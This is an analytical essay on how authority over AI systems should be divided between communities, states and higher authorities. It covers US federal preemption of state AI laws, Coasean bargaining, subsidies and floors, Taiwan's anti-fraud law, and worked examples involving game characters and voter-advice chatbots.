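A case in Colorado might have settled whether the federal government can override a state's AI law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, but on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on giving people notice. Butler's group said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the original law and had already postponed it once.

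Pressure also worked in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill failed in the state senate after a letter from the administration. Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator, so the bill evidently didn't turn Republican voters there against him.

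Congress has since come closer to a real exchange, in which states give up some authority in return for a federal standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's terms.

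| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Apply almost any law written specifically for AI, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models specifically, for three years | Published risk plans, incident reports, audits and licensed evaluators for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Put new duties on developers about transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks | Much the same, plus a federal power to suspend a dangerous model |
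| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Apply some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, or suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Evaluators who certify themselves, security rules, and a federal power to ask a court to block a model |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take over the House of Representatives in January, and in November Trahan called for a version of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

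### Burdens and dangers

One argument for a national rule is that a strict state burdens the others. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a training rule in California can change what people in Ohio get, and fifty different rules could make models slower and more expensive to build. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid such a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The pork producers made the same kind of complaint in the Supreme Court and lost. The burden is largest for rules about training. Rules about deployment are easier to follow state by state, since a company can show a warning only to users in Idaho.

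The other argument is that a lax state endangers people elsewhere. If a model helps criminals break into computers, the victims may live anywhere, while the developer's home state gets the jobs and taxes. This is a classic harmful spillover, and it is a reason to make the lax state do more, but not to stop another state from being strict.

So only the argument about burdens can support a ban on stricter state laws. Anyone who proposes such a ban should have to show how large the burden is, for instance what it costs a developer to comply with Illinois law once it complies with California's. Trahan's November version would deal with lax states but leave part of the burden in place, so it is unlikely to satisfy companies that want a single set of rules.

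The distinction between development and deployment is also hard to apply. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would preserve state laws on activities at or after deployment. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that courts would read the draft so generously, and expects them to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain pork worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which a federal law already governed. A state law on children's chatbots could fail in the same way if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

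### The federal case and the states' reply

Bullock makes the strongest case for federal authority, despite opposing the June draft as written. Illinois requires frontier developers to have independent audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because the developers pay the auditors, auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. In California, xAI met its legal duty to publish a safety framework with what Bullock calls a barebones document. Under the June draft, a federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum standards for published plans. Trahan's office says the agency's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Few states could match that, and assessing a frontier model takes much the same skill everywhere, so a federal agency would offer an economy of scale in Pelkmans's sense.

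Leaving frontier models to the states is also less realistic than it sounds, because the federal government has already intervened without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock thinks a statute with proper procedures would be better than more decisions of this kind. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

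The states' defenders reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft takes the current floor on state AI legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Some of the draft's provisions were copied almost word for word from California's law, which supports the point that the states acted first. A national ban on state laws would have made it harder for Congress to learn from the states in this way. It could also block stricter rules that states are considering now. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER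 Act* (2026) requires a report at least every six months, and only from the very largest developers. Its section on state laws would probably rule out the Massachusetts version.

Evaluating a system every four months isn't necessarily better than every six, because a licensed evaluator may catch more in two evaluations a year than an unlicensed one does in three. But if Massachusetts can't try the four-month schedule, nobody will find out which works better.

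Sponsors of the federal bills answer that states would still help to enforce the national standard. State attorneys general could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, so enforcement would not depend on the federal government alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a state may not sue over a violation while the federal attorney general has a case on it, and a later federal suit puts the state's on hold. A lenient federal settlement could therefore leave a state with nothing to pursue.

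On this evidence, the federal government has a good claim to set standards for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because the danger crosses borders and the work needs rare expertise. Its claim to stop states from going further is weaker, and it has hardly any claim over how a state's schools or police use AI.

### Signs that the centre would do worse

The most familiar danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Critics saw signs of it in Anthropic's draft bill, under which evaluators could certify themselves and developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for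 a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a clearer role, including over standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz answered that the proposed standard was not very strong.

Companies often write draft bills, and legislators can reject them, so a company's having written a draft doesn't prove capture. Who licenses, pays and can overrule the evaluators is better evidence. Illinois's law has some of the same faults by those measures. A state can also be easier to capture than Congress, especially if one developer is among its largest employers.

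A central body doesn't need local knowledge to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but whether a chatbot suits a particular school depends on the pupils, the teachers and what they already use. The body will probably write a poor rule for schools if it doesn't know how they handle the problem now and gives them no way to tell it. The EU requires the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law, and to consider regional and local conditions where appropriate. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive safety reports, but that would mainly give the states information from developers and do little to inform Washington about local conditions.

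A central rule is also more dangerous if nobody can easily undo it. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but Bullock worried about the laws that states would not pass in the meantime, and about getting stuck with a federal standard that was good enough only for 2026. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Hashim objected that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act gives officials more discretion. According to a summary from Trahan's office, they could raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as a frontier model, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, which they would need if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

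The clearest warning is against banning local action without setting a standard in its place. The 2025 moratorium was the plainest case, and the June draft had smaller gaps of the same kind. The draft would have overridden part of a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, and offered voluntary standards instead. On Bullock's reading, it would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, although it contained no child-safety provisions. Trahan's office said general laws against abuse material would survive, but those laws cover the images, while the Texas law also covers the people who build the tools. A platform would make the same mistake if it stopped its forums from writing their own rules about leaked photographs and then wrote none itself.

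## Remedies short of taking the decision away

Even when a higher authority would do better than a community, it doesn't have to take over the whole decision. It can make the community publish what it does, charge it for the harm, or set a minimum standard and leave the rest alone. Lighter remedies preserve more of the local fit and are usually easier to reverse if they turn out to be mistaken. This is the usual order, from the most local authority to the least:

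| Remedy | What the community still decides |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Everything, if it publishes what it does |
| Blocking or filtering by neighbours | Everything except whether others accept what it sends them |
| Bargaining and compensation | Whatever it hasn't agreed to give up |
| Liability | Everything, but it pays for the injuries it causes |
| Taxes and subsidies | Everything, at a price someone else sets |
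| Floor | Anything above the minimum |
| Seats or vetoes for outsiders | The same questions, but no longer alone |
| Agreement among communities | Whatever the agreement leaves open |
| Transfer to a higher authority | Nothing on this question |

The order is rough, since a very high tax can leave a community less freedom than a mild floor. The invented town whose AI assistant warns residents about bad tradespeople is a convenient test for most of these remedies. Its warnings produced 160 extra false statements a month about outsiders, who lost $8,000.

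### Disclosure and blocking

A disclosure rule would make the town publish the assistant's instructions, its error rate and the share of errors that concern outsiders. A roofer could then find out why customers had stopped calling. Disclosure costs the town little money, but it works only if someone reads the figures and can act on them. The roofer has no vote in the town, and residents may be relieved to learn that 80% of the harm falls elsewhere. Publishing the wrong details can also help wrongdoers, such as scammers looking for a forum without an AI filter.

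Neighbours can also protect themselves without reaching any agreement with each other. The next town could tell its own assistant to ignore warnings copied from the first, much as servers on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites, can refuse posts from a server they distrust. But blocking works only on channels the neighbour controls, and much of the harm doesn't pass through them. If a customer in the first town reads a false warning there, the roofer in the next town still loses the job. A woman can't block a deepfake model on a stranger's computer. Another drawback is that a filter that rejects everything from a town loses its accurate warnings too.

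### Bargaining and compensation

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) asked what would happen if the two sides of a dispute could make a deal. A London doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen, found the machinery's noise unbearable and won a court order against it. Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise, if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid for quiet. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the machinery runs only if it is worth more than the harm, whoever wins in court.

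Economists call this the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) distinguishes the claim that the result is efficient whoever starts with the right from the claim that it is also the same. The first holds if the parties are rational and bargaining is free. The second requires further conditions, including that wealth doesn't limit what people can offer. For example, a poor roofer might refuse $5,000 to accept a ruined reputation but be unable to pay $500 to protect it.

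Suppose the town's warnings are worth $5,000 a month to residents, after their own losses, and cost 40 outsiders $8,000. If the outsiders have the right to stop the warnings, the town won't pay the $8,000 needed to get their agreement. If the town has the right to continue, the outsiders can offer it $6,000 to stop. The warnings end either way, for a net gain of $3,000 a month. But if finding the outsiders, agreeing who pays what and checking that the town keeps its word costs $100 a month per outsider, the total is $4,000, which is more than the deal would gain. The warnings then continue if the town started with the right, and stop if the outsiders did.

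Bargaining therefore works much better for two towns whose officials know each other than for the thousands of women in the deepfake models. If those women had to pay people to stop sharing the models, others would have a reason to make more of them. Coase treats harm as reciprocal, since protecting the doctor hurts the confectioner, and asks which harm is more serious. That comparison, though sensible for noise, is a poor way to decide whether someone may make sexual images of a stranger, because the women's claim doesn't depend on how much the images are worth to the people who want them.

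### Liability

Under liability, the community makes its own decisions but compensates the people it injures, so it has a reason to consider their losses. Liability works only if victims know they were injured and can prove the cause, and if the defendant can be found and can pay. If only 8 of the 160 false statements lead to successful claims of $50, the town pays $400 for $8,000 of harm. A court could multiply each award by 20, but it would need an audit to know the right multiplier.

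Liability can also weaken victims' reasons to avoid harm. Coase illustrated this with a railway whose engines set fire to crops. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year, costs $50 to run and burns $60 of crops, so it is worth running. A second train would add $100 of services but cost another $50 and burn another $60 of crops, a net loss of $10. Liability would stop the second train. But if the railway pays for every burnt crop, farmers have no reason to leave the strip beside the track unplanted, and more crops may burn. Similarly, a roofer who expects full compensation might not bother to correct an out-of-date public register entry that keeps triggering false warnings. Courts can reduce an award when the victim ignored an easy precaution, but they shouldn't reduce it because the victim failed to keep every photograph of themselves off the internet.

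### Taxes and subsidies

A regulator could instead charge the town $50 for each false statement about an outsider, using an audited sample to estimate the number. The town would owe the full $8,000 even if nobody complained, and could choose the cheapest way to reduce the charge. The regulator needs a good estimate of the harm, and a rich community may prefer to pay and change nothing. The victims also get nothing unless the government passes the money to them.

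The alternative is to pay communities for safeguards that protect their neighbours. In the earlier model of two towns that check their AI assistants' answers, each town spent too little because it ignored the benefit to the other. With a spillover of *k* = 0.3, the cautious town (*m* = 3) spent $2,100 a month instead of the $2,400 that would have been best for both towns together, and the relaxed town (*m* = 1) spent $700 instead of $1,600. The formulas in Simpson's slides let us calculate the subsidy that would close each gap.

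If a subsidy covers a fraction *s*<sub>i</sub> of the bill, checking costs the town *p*(1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>) per unit instead of *p*, and the town buys *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*)/[*p*(1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)]. Setting this equal to the best level, [*m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*) + *m*<sub>j</sub>*k*]/*p*, gives

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>j</sub>*k* / [*m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *k*) + *m*<sub>j</sub>*k*]

which is the neighbour's share of the total benefit from town *i*'s checking.

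- Cautious town: 0.3 / (2.1 + 0.3) = 12.5%
- Relaxed town: 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 56.25%

The town that cares less about safeguards gets the higher subsidy rate, even though *k* is the same in both directions. Most of the benefit from its checking goes to its cautious neighbour, whose residents care a great deal about safeguards. The cautious town's checking mostly benefits its own residents, because the relaxed town hardly minds.

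If each town pays the other's subsidy, the cautious town sends $900 a month to its neighbour and receives $300. Compared with when they ignored each other, the cautious town gains about $120 a month and the relaxed town about $320. The relaxed town lost $680 under a central rule that imposed the same spending but split the bill equally.

The formula assumes that whoever sets the rates knows what each town wants and has no other motive. If the relaxed town could convince the authority that it cared only half as much as it does, its rate would rise to 72%. Sorens (2016), in *Vertical Fiscal Gaps and Economic Performance*, makes the broader public-choice objection that politicians and lobbyists pursue their own interests when grants are handed out. Sorens cites evidence that American states receive more federal money when their politicians belong to the same party as those in Washington, and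 that lobbying heavily influences grants in Norway. Grants may also encourage overspending and make it harder for voters to tell who is responsible for a bad service. Sorens suggests that the central government could take over the policy if a spillover is serious enough.

This evidence concerns government budgets in general, and some of it supports subsidies. Counties in California received more money if they were near the state capital, but also if their services benefited other places more. A single published rate for every town would be less accurate than the formula but would leave less to lobby for.

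### Floors

A floor takes one part of the decision away from a community and leaves it the rest. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of American religious groups, which may shun members for dressing immodestly but may not physically abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. A floor for AI systems might require a human to check any accusation against a named person, or limit how widely a town shares its camera data. A community can't pay to keep doing what a floor forbids, as it can with a tax. But a floor works only if someone can describe the harm in advance, enforce the rule and update it.

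In the two-town example, a spending floor of $1,600 a month raises the relaxed town's checking to the best level and leaves the cautious town's at $2,100. This achieves about 95% of the gain from the best tailored rule, and the authority needs to get only one number right. But it makes the relaxed town about $320 a month worse off and the cautious town $740 better off, whereas both gained under the subsidies. The relaxed town should bear the cost if the checking prevents its own assistant from injuring people next door, but a subsidy is fairer if the town is providing a service its neighbours would otherwise lack, such as a filter that catches scams before they spread.

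### Seats, vetoes and the number who must agree

When effects are too varied to describe in a rule, the town could give outsiders a part in the decision. Tradespeople from nearby towns might get two of the seven seats on the panel that sets the assistant's rules. They could explain problems that residents hadn't noticed, though residents could still outvote them. A veto would protect them better, but anyone with a veto can demand large concessions for not using it. Both remedies work only if the outsiders are known and organised enough to choose representatives.

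In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how many parties should have to agree to a decision. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* uses two curves. The first is the harm that a member expects from other people's decisions, which falls as more members have to agree and reaches zero when everyone must, because nobody will accept an injury without enough compensation. The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises with each extra party and rises steeply near unanimity, when any member can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

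Suppose ten towns share an AI assistant. Each expects to lose $100 a month for every town whose consent isn't needed, and bargaining costs each town $10 times the square of the number that must agree. These numbers are again invented:

| Towns that must agree | Expected harm | Bargaining cost | Total per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $10 | $910 |
| 5 | $500 | $250 | $750 |
| 8 | $200 | $640 | $840 |
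| 10 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Five is the best number here. If the expected loss were $200 for each town instead of $100, it would be worth requiring all ten to agree. Buchanan and Tullock likewise thought people would insist on near-unanimity where a decision could badly harm an individual, and accept less for ordinary public business. Their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes a compromise used in some American cities, where 20% of nearby property owners could block an exception to zoning rules but one owner alone could not.

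*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) notes that real cost curves may be less well behaved than the ones in the book. More basically, unanimity protects only the people whose agreement the rule requires. If the shared assistant harms an eleventh town, the ten can all agree to ignore that harm. Buchanan and Tullock propose adding places to the group as long as the spillovers from leaving them out cost more than the extra bargaining.

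They also expected both costs to be high among people with very different values, and concluded that such people should decide fewer things together. This is a good reason to keep vetoes over AI systems narrow. A congregation and an art forum might agree on the use of strangers' photographs, but they would probably never finish negotiating about blasphemy.

### Taiwan's assembly and its law on scam advertisements

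Taiwanese users have no vote on Facebook's advertising rules, so they are outsiders to decisions that can cost them their savings. In 2024 Taiwan gave some of them a say and then imposed minimum standards on the platforms.

The assembly met online on 23 March 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages, received 1,760 valid replies, and chose participants from these to match the population by sex, age and region. The 447 who took part met in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who did digital work. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 participants completed surveys both before and after the assembly. About 88% of the group had at least a college degree, although Tang's account in AI Frontiers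 describes the group as also matching the population by education.

The deliberation also covered more than scam advertisements. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four questions about how platforms should deal with false information and whether they or the government should take the lead. After deliberating, 85.5% of participants wanted large fines for platforms whose use of AI damaged the integrity of information, slightly fewer than before. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms changed the most, falling 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%.

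The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act was promulgated on 31 July. Tang presents the law as a result of the assembly, but the ministry claims only that the assembly's findings were in line with the cabinet's draft. Large majorities already favoured fines before deliberation, so the assembly probably did more to show public support for the law than to shape it.

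Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* sets out the platforms' duties, which at first applied to services run by Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Platforms must verify advertisers, label advertisements that contain deepfakes of people, publish yearly reports and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of an official notice. A platform that fails to act on a notice can be liable, together with the advertiser, to people the scam deceived. The government can restrict access to a service for serious or persistent violations. Platforms still choose how to detect scams and what other advertising to accept. Foreign companies without an office in Taiwan must name a local representative, so the government has someone to hold accountable.

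Enforcement began with small clerical problems. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* reports that Meta blamed some late removals on notices that the Taipei city government sent on paper. Staff had to retype the web addresses and confused the number 1 with the letter l. The ministry moved the notices online, but it also fined Meta NT$2.5 million, bringing the company's total fines to NT$18.5 million (about US$600,000).

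The scam advertisements were still appearing in 2026, although Tang wrote that they were gone by 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million of them in Taiwan since March 2024. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) reports that more than 3.1 million were removed in the first half of 2026 and early July. Removals can rise because detection improves, so these figures don't show how many people the advertisements reached. But 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* puts fraud losses at NT$164.3 billion over two years, and opposition legislators complain that fines have averaged only NT$31,000 a case, or about US$1,000. Fines that low do little to hold a company of Meta's size to a minimum standard.

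### Agreements and Valencia's water tribunal

Communities can also make binding agreements with one another. Sorens notes that American states do this for nursing licences, fisheries, ports and bridges. Agreements between states can require the consent of Congress. This safeguard is useful because communities sometimes cooperate at other people's expense. For instance, three towns could agree that their AI purchasing assistants will favour one another's firms and reject everyone else's.

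An agreement lasts longer if someone can settle disputes under it. Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have managed shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years. According to the Cosmos Institute, an association of irrigators on each canal divides the water and checks that its members follow the rules. The Tribunal de las Aguas sits above the associations and settles disputes between them. It has met every Thursday morning at a door of the city's cathedral for at least 500 years. The political economist Elinor Ostrom called such arrangements "nested enterprises" because small institutions keep working inside larger ones.

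Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) explains why the tribunal takes so little authority away. The farmers of each canal elect one of the judges. When a case involves a canal, its judge takes no part and the others decide by that canal's own rules. The farmers therefore get a judgment from people who understand irrigation but come from other canals, and no higher body rewrites their rules.

A platform could copy Valencia's tribunal of irrigators by having each forum elect a moderator to a panel that hears complaints about the others. This would be harder to make work, because Valencia's farmers depend on the same river, can see one another's fields and will need their neighbours' cooperation next summer, whereas the members of a forum can close it and open another under a new name. The tribunal also has no judge to represent people who don't farm. Moderators on a panel would share an interest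 in being left alone, so the people their forums affect would need seats too.

### When to go straight to a higher authority

Transferring the decision requires a body with reach, knowledge and restraint, which were hard to combine in the European and American cases. Coase warned that officials work under political pressure and apply general rules where they don't fit, though he thought regulation was most likely to help when many people are affected and bargaining is expensive. It usually makes sense to start with the lightest remedy that has a real chance of working, and to try a stronger one if the measured harm doesn't fall. But outsiders are still harmed when a remedy fails, and sometimes that harm is too serious to risk trying a lighter remedy first.

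Liability, taxes and disclosure are not enough when the harm would be grave and irreversible. Liability and taxes let a community release a model if it is willing to pay, and disclosure may reveal the danger only after people have downloaded the model. In such cases, a higher authority should be able to stop the release until someone has tested the model. The harm has to be serious as well as permanent, because trivial errors, such as telling someone the wrong closing time for a restaurant, can't be undone either.

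Bargaining and liability also fail when nobody can identify or pay the victims. No one knows in advance whom a recipe for a dangerous chemical will hurt, and money can't compensate the dead. On its own, though, this justifies nothing stronger than a tax or a minimum standard, because neither requires identifying the victims.

The case for a higher authority is much stronger if a single defector can cause the damage. Suppose 200 groups agree not to release a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of breaking its promise each year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. An agreement that almost everyone keeps would help a lot against false warnings about roofers, but it would probably fail to prevent the model's release for even a year.

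A model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen meets all these conditions. The Cosmos Institute would leave most questions about AI to professional bodies and other intermediate institutions, but it thinks dangerous capabilities and the security of frontier models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) need coordination by a state or between states. The higher authority would still need to control only the testing, security and release of such a model, and could leave its tone, dialect and everyday rules to the communities that use it. But its authority has to cover every group that could release one. If 199 of the 200 groups are in one country and the last is abroad, a national ban won't cover the last one, and the countries involved will need an agreement.

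## The criteria in order, applied to two AI systems

Few disputes about a community's AI system involve pathogens. In the rest, it makes sense to ask the easiest questions first, because many complaints will fail before anyone has to audit logs or compare budgets. The six questions below are this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tried them on a real dispute. The "challenger" is whoever wants to limit the community's authority.

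| Question | Who has to show it | Answer that ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the decision impose a kind of effect that counts on people who had no say? | The challenger, with access to the community's records | No: the community decides |
| 2. Is the outside share large relative to the value of local variation? | The challenger shows the harm, and the community shows what a common rule would cost it | No: the community decides |
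| 3. Can the outsiders avoid the effect, refuse it or get compensation? | The community | Yes, at little cost to them: the community decides |
| 4. Is the effect reversible? | The challenger names a credible route to grave, permanent harm, and the community then shows that the risk is low | None |
| 5. Would an available higher authority do better? | That authority | No: the community keeps the decision |
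| 6. Which is the lightest remedy that reaches the harm? | Whoever wants a heavier one | The choice of a remedy |

The weighing in question 2 doesn't apply to grave injuries to particular people, such as those caused by sexual deepfakes. Under question 4, if the harm is reversible, the community's rule stays in force until the challenger wins, but if the harm is grave and permanent, the community has to wait until the dispute is resolved. When no authority would do better, outsiders can still block, bargain or sue under existing law.

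The body that asks these questions may gain power from the answers. A platform that hears a complaint about one of its forums, for example, should let someone else answer question 5.

Every decision should have a review date, perhaps a year away. The review should come sooner if other communities copy the rule, the developer replaces the underlying model, or the higher authority gains or loses powers. An authority that has restricted a community should have to justify the restriction again at the review, and the restriction should lapse if it can't. If the restriction is meant to prevent grave and permanent harm, it should stay in place until the review is finished.

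Article 7 of the EU's AI Act has a similar list of factors, which the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk category, where stricter duties apply. They include how many people the harm could reach, whether those people can realistically opt out, how easily the outcome could be reversed and what redress existing law offers. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, which is stricter than question 4. The Commission may remove a use from the category once it no longer poses a significant risk. The factors have no order and no single one is decisive, so the Commission has a great deal of discretion.

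### Game characters that speak for a community

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that companies that decide which views a language model repeats gain power over what people know. They want to return some of that power to different people depending on what the system is for. They illustrate this with characters in a video game and a chatbot that advises voters, two imaginary systems chosen because they are so different.

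The characters are the allies, enemies and bystanders whom the player meets but doesn't control. A language model can now improvise their dialogue. Game studios often employ few people from the groups they depict, and both studios and models tend to produce stereotypes. Peter and Devlin would therefore let each community train its own LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts a shared model, and license it to studios. The community could withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline. Peter and Devlin cite the Māori, who developed data representing themselves and licensed it on their own terms.

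They reject the milder option of a studio that consults communities but keeps control, because the studio could collect cheap data and leave the communities no way to withdraw. They also don't think different communities need to agree. Even a single community can split, as when some bankers dislike the general bankers' model and train one for "bankers for Bitcoin".

Suppose an association on a fishing island trains such a model. Of the island's 2,000 people, 1,900 belong to the association and voted on how the characters should talk. The other 100 had no say in how half a million players will come to see them. That effect counts, whereas the effect on players does not, because they chose the game. If all islanders are affected equally, the outside share is 5%. The value of local variation is high, because a common rule for how all peoples talk would bring back the stereotypes. The test ends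 at question 2 and the association decides, as Peter and Devlin would want.

The test adds a caution about splitting. The 100 can train their own version only if they have the money and skill, which Peter and Devlin acknowledge many communities lack. Even then, it helps them only if a studio agrees to use it. If the association had 200 members instead of 1,900, the outside share would be 90%, and the association would have a weak claim to speak for the island. The obvious remedy is to give the other islanders a vote, which keeps the decision on the island.

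Suppose the association of 1,900 is the same as before, except that its characters describe the people of the nearby mainland as thieves. The mainlanders object to what the characters tell players about them, so their objection is more than disapproval of how the islanders live. If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains 60 demeaning remarks about mainlanders and 3 about islanders, and each remark does the same harm, the outside share of the harm is 60 out of 63, or about 95%.

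The association might reply that the old rivalry is part of island life and that islanders should include it if they are to portray themselves honestly. This argument has some force for a story about the feud, where players can tell that the game doesn't endorse what a character says. It is much weaker for a game about something else, where the remarks come up whenever a player mentions the mainland.

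The mainlanders can't avoid the effect by refusing to play, because the people they meet may have played. They could license characters of their own in response, but only if a studio wants them. The studio can change the dialogue in an update, which makes the harm mostly reversible, so the game can stay on sale while the parties argue.

The studio is the available higher authority. Its contracts cover the characters, and it can see what they say. It is good at finding insults but bad at portraying islanders, which is why Peter and Devlin wanted to take the portrayal away from it. The lightest remedy that works is therefore a minimum standard for what characters say about other real peoples, with a way for those peoples to complain. The association keeps control over its dialect, its humour and its account of itself.

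Peter and Devlin foresee a more extreme version of this problem. They think communities that advocate violence against others should arguably get no platform, and that studios may need to moderate what the characters say. Under the test, a studio can step in earlier but takes away less control. For example, a community that tells cruel jokes about its neighbours loses control only of those jokes.

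### A chatbot that advises voters

Peter and Devlin want democratic institutions or trusted third parties to be in charge of AI voter advice. They worry mainly that voters are turning to commercial chatbots, which nobody designed or tested to give impartial advice. This gives private companies, many of them foreign, influence over what citizens know. Peter and Devlin also oppose letting each party run its own model, since this could create echo chambers and polarise voters. Under their proposal, parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design the system, and a central authority would settle their disagreements.

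The voting chatbot also needs different technical choices from the game. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, tends to make the answers more alike. This is a drawback for the game, where villagers shouldn't all sound the same, but useful for the chatbot, which should give every voter the same account of a party's pension policy. A game character should speak from one point of view, while the chatbot should present a range of reasonable ones and shouldn't tailor its advice to a user's existing politics.

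Suppose a party with 200,000 members, in a country with 10 million voters, offers a chatbot that it presents as a neutral guide to the election. The effects that count under the test are its false statements to voters, including those about other parties. Winning votes by honest persuasion is not an injury, because otherwise every losing party would have a claim against the winner.

False statements are a realistic worry. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested two chatbots built to inform German voters, comparing their accounts of party positions with the parties' own answers on 38 political statements. Wahl.Chat differed from the parties in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE in more than half. Many of Wahl.Chat's differences were mild, such as "neutral" in place of "agree", but in 5.5% of cases it gave the opposite of the party's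 answer. For example, the liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology that it would probably disagree.

If a wrongly informed electorate harms every voter equally, the outside share is 9.8 million out of 10 million, or 98%. The party's own members may gain from the errors, so they have little reason to correct them. Local variation has little value in what the chatbot says a party has promised, because the promises are the same whoever asks, but it has more value in how the chatbot explains them. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), based on more than 150,000 chatbot answers about American races, reports significant gaps between responses to English and Spanish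 questions. A Spanish-speaking community group might well do better than a national body at explaining the facts in its members' language.

The election result binds everyone, including voters who distrust the chatbot and use something else. A rival party can't correct false statements that it never sees, and there is no sensible way to compensate it in money for a lost seat. The developer can correct the chatbot overnight, but the country can't easily rerun the election, so any check has to come before voting starts.

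Germany has a higher authority whose record can be judged. Its Federal Agency for Civic Education has run the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire, for major elections since 2002. A panel that includes young voters, political scientists and statisticians helps choose the statements, and the parties supply their answers. Users can give double weight to the statements they care about most, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the user's. People used it more than 21 million times for the 2021 federal election, according to *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024).

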